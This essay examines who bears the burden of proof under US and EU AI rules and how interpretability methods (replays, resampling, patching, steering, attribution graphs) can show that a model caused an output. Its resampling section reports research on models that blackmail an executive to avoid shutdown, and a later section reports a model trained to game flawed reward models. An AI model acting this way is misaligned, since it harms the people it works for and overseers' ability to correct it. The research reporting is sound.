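Suppose evaluators test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the results are inconclusive. The model stays unreleased if the developer carries the burden of persuasion, but goes on sale if the government carries it.

Today's state laws generally let developers release their models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety protocols that describe how they assess and reduce serious risks. When both were still bills, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw them as part of a shift from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over an earlier California bill. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, which can include a model using deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. These duties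 to publish and report are at most burdens of production, which require developers to provide evidence but not to persuade anyone with it.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models require more but leave the first decision to the developer. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice have to assess the most serious risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how these companies must divide responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking those risks. Dividing responsibility this way makes it clearer who is accountable inside a company, but the model can still go on sale without a regulator's approval.

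In the United States, practice has already moved ahead of federal statute. Hashim and colleagues describe approval before release as effectively the Trump administration's current approach. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given the companies building the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. They differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear.

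The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which required published documentation and risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with more requirements for larger developers. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that this version would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment and would have overridden some new state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place and has no binding federal safety standards. The developer would have to submit to outside checks, but inconclusive biological-weapons results would not violate any federal standard, so it could presumably release the model unless the government made a case for stopping it.

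Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to putting the burden of persuasion on developers, because they could not release a model until the regulator approved it. That burden would be much lighter if approval required passing a standard set of tests than if it required a convincing argument that no serious danger remains. Independent verification organisations would check the models under both MONITOR and FRONTIER.

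The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), co-sponsor Celeste Maloy said that companies should be able "to show they've done their homework" before wide use. Her remark and the requirement that models meet government standards suggest that developers would carry the burden. But Hashim and colleagues also describe a power for the Commerce Secretary to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, which suggests that the government would have to find a danger first. An inconclusive test could therefore count against either side, depending on whether a standard requires the developer to rule out the danger.

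Another part of the draft would let the government require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing such a limit wouldn't require anyone to prove that a particular model was dangerous. Most of the draft, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take 18 months to come into effect.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026, puts the burden on the government. To have a judge block a model, the Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe (Neely, 2026, *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If the biological-weapons results were inconclusive, the government would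 probably lose.

Those figures specify how large the harm has to be but not how probable, and probability matters at least as much in a decision about release. A 5% chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected 50 deaths, but a judge may not regard a 5% chance as an imminent risk. Neely expects the definition of "imminent" and the burden of proof to matter more than the headline numbers.

It also matters who has to go to court. If an agency can block a model by itself, the developer has to challenge the decision, and American judges often defer to an agency's technical findings. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to persuade a judge before it can block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Involving a judge early is defensible, though, because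 a mistaken order could keep a useful model from millions of people.

### What companies have promised to show

Some developers' own policies place a heavier burden on them than the law does, but only for models they judge to be especially capable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with "High" capability in areas such as biological weapons. An internal group reviews the evidence and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

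The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case before general release once a model reaches certain capability levels. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how the company had reduced them. The case included evidence about alignment, but the policy didn't require that evidence to come from the model's internals.

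Under each policy, a company must make a positive case only if it concludes that a model has reached a threshold, or can't rule that out. If the company's tests miss a dangerous ability, it may never have to make the case.

The table below compares these rules. For the three bills it follows Hashim and colleagues' comparison, which covers testing and standards without mentioning interpretability.

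| Rule | Question | Who has to prove what | Standard | Evidence from inside the model mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, ordinary rule | Harm | Claimant: damage, defect and causal link | National standard, often high | No |
| EU directive, excessive difficulties | Harm | Claimant: defect or causal link is likely. Developer can then rebut | "Likely" for the claimant | Yes, in a recital, as something too hard for claimants to explain |
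| EU directive, state-of-knowledge defence | Harm | Developer: nobody could have discovered the defect | Most advanced accessible knowledge | No |
| US negligence and product liability | Harm | Claimant, including causation | More likely than not | No |
| California's AB 316 | Harm | Claimant still proves causation, but the developer can't blame the AI's autonomy | More likely than not | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Release | Developer publishes its protocols but needs no approval | None for release | No |
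| FRONTIER Act, revised | Release | Developer undergoes outside checks. Government probably has to justify a block | No binding federal safety standards | Not in the comparison |
| MONITOR Act | Release | Developer has to obtain approval | Set by the approval process | Not in the comparison |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Release and harm | Developer has to meet government standards. Government can block a model, and developers are liable for unintended actions | "Unacceptably dangerous" for a block | Not in the comparison |
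| Anthropic's draft | Release | Government has to persuade a judge | Imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear |
| Company policies, 2025 versions | Release | Developer has to satisfy its own decision-makers | Set by the company | Not required |

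## What it means to say that something caused an output

Under nearly all the liability rules above, the claimant must prove causation. But an output has many causes, and evidence that something can cause a kind of mistake may not show that it caused a particular mistake.

### Five causes of one wrong dose

Suppose the doctor's note in the dosing case used "mgm", an old abbreviation for milligrams. The model wrote the dose in grams, the hospital's software accepted it, and the patient received an overdose. Investigators could find a cause in five different places:

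| Where the cause lies | What happened | What would have prevented the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The note said "mgm" | The doctor writes "mg" |
| The internal state | The activations for that word pointed towards grams | Someone edits those activations |
| The training data | Scanners had turned "mgm" into "gm" in many old prescriptions | The developer corrects or removes them |
| The surrounding software | The ordering system accepted any dose | The system rejects doses above a safe limit |
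| The decision to deploy | The hospital used the model's doses without a pharmacist's check | The hospital requires the check |

The overdose would not have happened if any one of these had been different, so all five are causes. Their contributions don't have to add up to 100%, and proving that one was a cause doesn't rule out another. The internal state comes between the note and the answer, so someone who finds that the activations pointed towards grams has learned how the note led to the overdose. The note and the missing pharmacist are still causes.

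Different investigators of the overdose will look for different causes on this list. A court looks for one that somebody had a legal duty to prevent, which could be the hospital's decision or the developer's choice of data, but not an activation. An engineer wants the one whose repair will prevent the most future errors, perhaps the bad prescriptions. A regulator may care most about the missing dose limit if other hospitals use the same ordering system. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) makes a similar point about levels of explanation. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal.

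### "Can cause" and "did cause"

American courts already separate two claims about causation. General causation means that something is capable of causing a type of harm, while specific causation means that it caused the harm to this person. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in a manual for judges, use smoking as an example. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Bradford Hill found that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. That helped establish that smoking causes lung cancer, but non-smokers get lung cancer too, so the studies couldn't show why a particular smoker had it. (The manual has had a newer edition since 31 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*.)

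Statisticians make nearly the same distinction between the "effects of causes" and the "causes of effects". *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who took a drug for three years, developed diabetes, and wants to know whether she would have stayed healthy without it. The answer has to take into account that she took the drug and fell ill.

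In the dosing case, experiments might show general causation, meaning that "mgm" makes unit errors more common. But the model may sometimes write grams even when the note says "mg", so this patient's overdose could have happened anyway.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer a question at a higher one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the levels to a model that refuses some harmful requests:

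| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | Researchers can predict refusals from this layer | This layer produces the refusals |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them here affects refusals under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) |
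| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model gave harmful help, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

Like probing, association can reveal information that the model doesn't use. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language, and that detection might both trigger the refusal and leave a trace in the layer under study. The model would then still refuse if the trace were erased.

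An intervention rules this out, but the result is usually an average over many prompts. If refusals rise from 60% to 90% when researchers alter some activations, the alteration clearly matters. But it might not have stopped the one harmful answer that led to a lawsuit, since that prompt may be among the 10% the model still doesn't refuse. The result also doesn't show that the model needs those activations to refuse. Joshi and colleagues stress that an intervention can be sufficient to change behaviour without identifying a part that is necessary for it, because another part may do the same job.

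Researchers' wording often blurs these levels. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They blame this mostly on unsettled vocabulary. For example, "encodes" can mean that researchers can read something out of the activations or that the model uses it. The ambiguity may be harmless among specialists, but an expert who says in court that a circuit "controls" refusals should have to say whether anyone changed the circuit, and whether they did so on the prompt in dispute.

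### When two causes would each have been enough

Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" the factor in question. All five causes of the overdose pass this test. But the test fails when two causes are each enough to produce the harm.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither rock is a but-for cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

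The same thing could happen in the dosing case if the patient's file also contained a medication list that wrongly gave the dose in grams. If only the abbreviation or only the list were corrected, the other would still lead the model to write grams, so a doctor and a records clerk could each truthfully say that their own mistake made no difference.

One fix, proposed by Pearl and Joseph Halpern, is to remove one cause and then test the other. Once the medication list is corrected, the abbreviation does make a difference, so it counts as a cause. But the investigator has to choose a replacement for whatever is removed, and *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) warns that the replacement can itself be a new cause of the outcome. If someone silences a group of neurons by setting them to values the model doesn't normally produce, an error that persists may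 come from those values.

Courts have their own ways of handling the problem. In 2011, the UK Supreme Court considered several ways to prove causation in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Ltd; Knowsley Metropolitan Borough Council v Willmore*, which concerned cancers caused by asbestos. Lord Phillips explained that when two agents act together to cause a disease that can't be divided into shares, a defendant who wrongfully contributed to it is liable in full.

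The more familiar difficulty in neural networks is that one component can back up another. Suppose Suzy's rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Researchers have found components in language models that behave like Billy's rock. They do little until someone silences another component, and then they perform its function. This is another possible reason why Llama still favoured "Austin" after researchers silenced the "Dallas Texas" neurons.

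A developer might silence the circuit that a claimant blames, show that the harmful answer still appears, and argue that the circuit did not cause it. That would be weak evidence if a backup circuit could have produced the answer instead. If the harmful answer disappeared, that would be much stronger evidence for the claimant, because it would directly show that the answer depended on the circuit. Mueller recommends silencing components in combination and also switching them on where they are normally inactive. But even 1,000 components make 499,500 pairs to test, and far more groups of three.

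True overdetermination, in which both causes are active at once, may be rarer. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it among the components of a large language model. Components usually add to one another's effects, so removing one at least measurably weakens the output.

Mueller raises another problem for step-by-step explanations, which is that each step can cause the next without the first causing the last. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but nobody would say the boulder saved the hiker's life. An expert who has tested every link in a circuit separately therefore still needs to test whether the first step affected the final output.

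### The probability of necessity

Because a model's output is partly random, the but-for question often has to be about probabilities. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that both occurred.

Suppose investigators run the model many times on the patient's note, choosing at random whether it says "mgm" or "mg" and changing nothing else. The model wrongly writes grams in 40% of the runs with "mgm" and 10% of those with "mg". Of 1,000 runs with "mgm", about 400 go wrong, but only about 100 of the 1,000 would have gone wrong with "mg". So at most about 100 of the 400 errors would have happened anyway, and "mgm" was necessary for at least about 300 of them, or 75%.

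In general, let a be the rate of harmful answers with the phrase and b the rate without it. If a is larger than b, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between these bounds:

(a − b)/a ≤ PN ≤ min(a, 1 − b)/a

Here the lower bound is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4 = 75%. The upper bound is 0.4/0.4 = 100%, which would require that every run that goes wrong with "mg" would have gone right with "mgm". This could happen, since an odd abbreviation might occasionally lead the model to write out a check of the units. If the abbreviation never prevents an error, the answer is exactly 75%.

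The runs with "mgm" must be chosen at random. Comparing old hospital records with and without the abbreviation wouldn't be enough, because doctors who use it may also write messier notes. Sampling error is also a problem, although running a model another thousand times is much easier than recruiting another thousand patients.

A court that applies a more-likely-than-not standard should accept, on these figures, that the abbreviation was a but-for cause. That may help the developer more than the patient, since a doctor at the hospital wrote the abbreviation. But the patient can reply that a model sold to hospitals should be able to read hospital abbreviations. The court would also have to decide who should have prevented the error, which the figures don't show.

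Someone deciding whether to ban the abbreviation needs a different number from the same experiment. This is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that a run that went right with "mg" would have gone wrong with "mgm". Tian and Pearl's bounds put it between 33% and 44%. Most of the errors that occurred with the abbreviation would not have occurred without it, but adding it to a note that the model handled correctly would usually not cause an error.

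### Courts and the doubled risk

As a shortcut, some American courts let a claimant prove specific causation by showing that the exposure at least doubled the risk. A federal court in California required this in 2004 in litigation over silicone breast implants. The lower bound above explains the threshold. It equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, a divided by b. When the relative risk is 2, at least half the cases among exposed people would not have happened without the exposure. In the dosing case the relative risk is 4, well above that threshold.

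A claimant who fails the test may still be right, however, because the formula gives only a minimum. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which an exposure lowers the overall risk and yet was necessary for most of the harm that occurred with it. The same numbers could describe a software update that raises the error rate on typed notes from 10% to 40% but lowers it on scanned notes from 80% to 10%. For 1,000 notes of each type, total errors fall from 900 to 500, so the developer can fairly call the update an improvement. But 400 of the remaining errors are on typed notes, and at least 300 of those would not have happened under the old version, so the update was necessary for at least 60% of all the errors made with it. The overall improvement is a good argument for releasing the update, but it doesn't rule out that the update caused the error in a particular patient's typed note.

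Records of ordinary use can also reveal what an experiment misses. In an invented example from Tian and Pearl, 16 in 1,000 people die in a trial when given a drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, a relative risk of only 1.14. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died. Those who avoided it already account for all 28, so everyone who chose it would have survived without it, and the drug caused both deaths in that group.

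Courts disagree about how strictly to apply the doubling test. The UK Supreme Court held in *Sienkiewicz* that claimants don't have to prove a doubled risk. Green and colleagues report that some US courts insist on it, while others accept a smaller increase if there is evidence about the individual. For instance, if genetics causes half of the background cases of a disease and a claimant can rule out a genetic cause, a relative risk just above 1.5 may be enough.

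Interpretability could provide this type of individual evidence. If looking inside the model correctly ruled out half of the other ways it comes to write "grams", the 100 background errors per 1,000 runs would fall to 50, and the minimum probability that the abbreviation was necessary would rise from 75% to about 86%.

### Replaying the same run

Nobody can go back three years and withhold the drug from Alice, but investigators can come much closer to that kind of test with a model. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a neural network is a deterministic function, so researchers can observe it exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly. The randomness comes in when a program draws each word. If the operator has kept the weights, the input, the software and a record of the draws, an investigator can reproduce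 the harmful answer word for word, then change one thing and see whether the answer changes.

Showing how a particular answer would have gone after a change requires rerunning the model with the same random draws that produced the answer. New draws show only how the model might continue after the change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model's output names blue, "the color of the sea", as its favourite colour. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and generates the rest with new draws, the next words may be thanks to the user for asking. With the original draws, the output continues with "the color of lavender".

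Restarting the random number generator from the same seed isn't always enough. If the edited text is longer or shorter, the numbers can fall out of step with the words. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the generator's state for every token, which costs almost nothing. Their program, which they tested on two models with about eight billion weights each, then chooses the token t with the highest value of

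log p(t) + u(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability and u(t) is a random number drawn from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. To replay the run, the program keeps every u(t) and recalculates the probabilities for the edited text. This method has a useful stability property. If the model chose A over B when their probabilities were 60% and 40%, it will still choose A when an edit makes them 70% and 30%.

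In the dosing case, a replay could give a yes or no answer instead of "at least 75%". The investigator changes "mgm" to "mg", keeps the same random draws, and checks whether the model still writes grams.

The result does depend on how the program makes its draws. Suppose one program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes grams if the number is below 0.4 when the abbreviation is "mgm", or below 0.1 when it is "mg". Every draw that gives an error with "mg" also gives one with "mgm", so the abbreviation was necessary for 75% of the errors with "mgm". A second program treats "mgm" the same way but, for "mg", writes grams when the number is above 0.9. The error rates are still 40% and 10%, but no draw gives an error with both abbreviations, so "mgm" was necessary for all of its errors. No amount of testing with fresh draws could tell these programs apart. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024),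 in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, make the general point that two models of a process can make the same predictions about every intervention but different ones about counterfactuals.

For a real system, investigators can read the program to find out which method it used. But then whether a doctor's abbreviation caused an overdose might depend on an arbitrary detail of the code, which is a little uncomfortable. A court might reasonably prefer the 75% minimum, which holds for any program with those error rates.

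If nobody recorded the draws, investigators can use Ravfogel and colleagues' method to infer sets of draws that would have produced the observed text, and replay those. This gives a range of possible answers, and it relies on an assumption about how the program works. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that this kind of calculation always makes the observed token more likely in the replay. If grams and milligrams are the only options, knowing that the model wrote grams for "mgm" raises the chance that it would have written grams for "mg" from 10% to 25% under the Gumbel method, and the remaining 75% is the chance that it would have written milligrams.

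Joshi and colleagues think most counterfactual claims about models can't be verified without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for a short answer with a complete log, because the log shows what to hold fixed. It may be about right for an AI agent that spent an hour on the internet, since the websites it visited and the people it dealt with can't be held fixed in the same way.

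### What the edited part means

When investigators replay a run, they can change the model's internal state, not just the note. Suppose researchers have found a direction in the activations that they label "grams". They turn it down, keep the sampling draws fixed, and the model writes milligrams. This shows what the edit would have done in this case, but not whether the direction represents grams.

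Williams and colleagues distinguish the "vehicle" of a representation, the internal pattern itself, from its "content", what the pattern stands for. The replay changes the vehicle, which doesn't establish that the label describes its content correctly. The direction might instead respond to old-fashioned medical abbreviations, or to large quantities of anything. A direction for either could be active on this note, and turning it down could produce the same correct answer. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations to push a model towards, say, honesty or refusal. Successful steering gives them a way to control the behaviour, but the direction may still mix several concepts.

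There is evidence that such edits often change more than their labels suggest. Ravfogel and colleagues used fixed draws to compare text before and after several kinds of edit, including edits aimed at gender, and found that unrelated parts of the text changed too. Choosing between rival labels that fit the same results is the problem of identifiability, which a replay alone cannot solve.

An edit to the note doesn't raise this difficulty, because everyone can read what changed. A patient who only needs to show that the abbreviation led to the overdose can rely on the replay without saying anything about features. An expert who testifies that the model "took the dose to be in grams" must also defend the feature's label.

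## Evidence from changing the input, the internal state or the training data

After a failure, an investigator can change the text the model read, the activations it computed or the data it learned from, and see whether the output changes too. These experiments need different amounts of access. The patient in the dosing case could edit the doctor's note and query the model again without anyone's help, as long as the developer still offered that version. Editing activations requires a copy of the weights. Testing whether something in the training data caused the failure requires the data and enough computing power to train on it.

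### Editing the text and running the model again

The experiment with "mgm" and "mg" involved editing a prompt, but investigators can also edit the model's own chain of thought. In a method called resampling, they delete a chosen sentence and everything after it, then let the model continue from there, perhaps 100 times. They compare the outcomes with those of 100 continuations that keep the sentence. Resampling requires no access to the model's activations.

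*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study blackmail. In the test scenario, which Anthropic designed, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair, and their reasoning includes lines such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such a line does not by itself establish the motive for the threat.

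The researchers took 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled each sentence 100 times. They scored a sentence S by how much the outcomes changed without it:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome without S) ‖ p(outcome with S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. If the only outcomes were blackmail and no blackmail, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 54% would give a divergence of about 0.003.

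A model often restates a deleted idea a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect. So the researchers kept deleting the idea until the model stopped restating it, and looked only at continuations where it never reappeared. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four deletions, and their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, mattered more. Without this precaution, all types of sentence looked about equally important.

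Macar and colleagues suggest that the lines about survival are mostly rationalisations. Their experiment shows that the outcome hardly depended on whether the model wrote them. But a tendency towards self-preservation could act through the activations without appearing in the text, and deleting a sentence wouldn't remove that tendency.

The replacement text also matters, because if the new sentence means the same as the old one, the content being tested is still there. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that when a model replaces a sentence that expresses uncertainty or carries out a calculation, the new sentence is usually of the same type, while replacements for plans vary more.

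Writing the replacement by hand creates a different problem, because a sentence the model would never have written may have little effect on it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other transcripts barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A developer might insert a handwritten warning about units into the dosing transcript, find that the model still writes grams, and conclude that no warning would have helped, but the result would be weak evidence for that conclusion.

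Resampling can also test whether something in the prompt affects the answer through the written reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 transcripts in which it gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each transcript after the same question, with the hint removed, and ran the model 100 times from there. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The rate usually rose gradually, so the effect often could not be traced to a single sentence.

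The rejected job applicant from the discussion of European law could use similar evidence. Macar and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different gender or ethnicity. They grouped similar sentences from thousands of runs and measured how the chance of an interview changed just after each type of sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly reduced that chance, and some influential remarks were more common for some names than for others. This shows a pattern across many decisions, but to argue that a name affected one rejection, the applicant would need many reruns of the same application under a different name.

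Resampling can support a claim about a specific output, such as "replacing this sentence would have reduced the chance of blackmail from 80% to 30%". By the formula for the probability of necessity, there is then at least a 62.5% probability that the sentence was necessary for the blackmail. But with 100 reruns, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so detecting an effect as small as that of the self-preservation lines requires averaging over many transcripts.

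Many commercial services show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, or don't let them restart it partway through. As a result, a claimant can often test the effects of changing the prompt, but only the developer can do the same with the reasoning.

### Copying, adding and removing activations

Investigators who have the weights can intervene inside the model. One method, activation patching, starts with two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Dallas question and the same question about Oakland. The investigator saves the activations from the Oakland prompt, then runs the Dallas prompt and overwrites its activations at one layer and one token position with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Austin towards Sacramento, information that distinguishes the two cities affects the answer through that location. Repeating this at every location produces a map of where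 that information affects the answer.

The usual score is the fraction of the difference that the patch transfers:

(patched − original) / (other prompt − original)

For example, if the probability of "Sacramento" is 0% on the Dallas prompt, 90% on the Oakland prompt and 60% on the Dallas prompt after the patch, the patch transferred two-thirds of the difference. But it copied everything that differed at that location, so that fraction doesn't show what the numbers there represent.

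Steering changes something more specific. Researchers choose a direction v that they associate with a concept and add it to the activation h:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets how hard they push, and a negative α pushes against the concept. To remove the direction instead, they subtract however much of it the activation contains. If v has length one, that is

h ← h − (h·v)v

A direction that predicts a concept well may be poor for controlling the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a probe detected a concept accurately but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change what the model did.

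In July 2026, Anthropic researchers tested this kind of editing on Claude models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes their tool, the Jacobian lens, which associates each token in the vocabulary with a direction in the activations. The researchers measured how small changes at one layer alter the final layer, averaged the results over 1,000 texts, and used the average to work out which direction makes the model more likely to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text.

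They could then swap two concepts. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but the "spider" direction was active while the model processed it. If an activation had a reading of 5 for "spider" and 1 for "ant", the swap would make the readings 1 and 5 and leave everything outside those two directions unchanged. The swap changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6.

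The researchers repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step. The swap made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also found that swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. This is good evidence that the models often use the middle step. But the swap failed in at least 30% of trials on these simple questions, so an expert can't assume it would work on the prompt in dispute.

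### From "can cause" to "did cause"

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour. Suppose investigators add a "grams" direction while the model reads a note that says "mg", and the model writes grams. This shows that the direction can cause the error. But the direction may have been inactive when the model originally read this patient's note, in which case it didn't cause the original error.

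Even if a feature was active in the original run, the model may not have used it. In another of the Anthropic experiments, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in various languages, and the name of the language was present in its activations at similar rates whatever the task. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations and asked which language a Spanish passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish despite the same swap.

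To argue that the feature caused the error, an investigator therefore has to remove the feature from the original run. If the feature was active and the error disappears when only the feature is removed, the error depended on it in that run. The investigator should also remove other directions, using edits of the same size. If that also fixes the error, the edits may just be disrupting the model. When the answer is a single token, the investigator can read the effect directly from the model's probabilities, without repeated sampling.

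An edit that fails to change a model's answer is harder to interpret than one that succeeds. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The model's attention layers contain many units, called heads, which draw information from particular earlier words. When the researchers removed a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the inputs of about 3–10% of the heads, the model suggested generic aunt names instead. They suspected that they had to edit so many heads because others compensated for the edited ones. When they prevented the other heads from adjusting, editing fewer than half as many had the same effect. An investigator who had edited only a few heads could have wrongly concluded that the feature was irrelevant.

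Removing a feature in the wrong place can mislead in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet, and it ended the second line with "rabbit". They found "rabbit" features active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing those features at the line break changed the final word, but suppressing them at other tokens had no effect. An investigator who looked only at the point where the model wrote "rabbit" would have missed that it had planned the word in advance.

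The size of the edit also matters, because a but-for claim is about what would have happened without the feature. Researchers often push a feature well below zero instead of just removing it, which tests what would happen if something actively opposed it. An expert who reports that "suppressing" a feature fixed an error should have to say how strongly they suppressed it and whether setting it to zero would have been enough.

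### Tracing one answer through a readable stand-in

Researchers use patching and steering to test locations or features they already suspect are involved, and Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing to look for new candidates. Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP parts with a readable stand-in called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can contribute to all the later ones.

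To trace a particular answer, the researchers run the prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add correction terms so that the stand-in matches the original model exactly on that prompt. With these fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a multiplication:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. That feature's whole input is the sum of all such contributions. The network of features and contributions is called an attribution graph. The researchers prune this graph and group its features by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced reader can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and get an overall picture in one to two hours, though checking it takes longer.

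The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for "Austin" had one path in which "Dallas" activated "Texas", and another in which "capital" activated a group that makes naming a capital more likely. Both paths led to "say Austin". The graph also had a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which is the shortcut.

A graph like this describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it against Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model named things that weren't capitals. These results match the graph and would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence pairing Dallas with Austin.

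Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is the strongest evidence for the middle step. It shows that later parts of the model produce the capital of whichever state is present, and that this can override the shortcut. It doesn't show that Haiku would have failed to answer "Austin" if the "Texas" features had been absent rather than replaced, since the shortcut might have been enough.

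A feature can also be decisive without being the largest contributor. Lindsey and colleagues traced a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to please the flawed scoring systems used in training, for example by recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. Asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features representing those scoring flaws contributed only weakly, and less than other recipe-related paths. Yet suppressing these weak features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". A court that asked how much each path contributed would therefore find that the recipe paths contributed more, even though suppressing the weak features would have prevented the answer.

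### How far to trust the graph

The method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of prompts, partly because the stand-in was inaccurate. Even with 30 million features, the stand-in for Haiku had an average normalised error of 21.7% in reproducing the MLP outputs. The error was 11.5% for the small model, whose next token its stand-in matched half the time.

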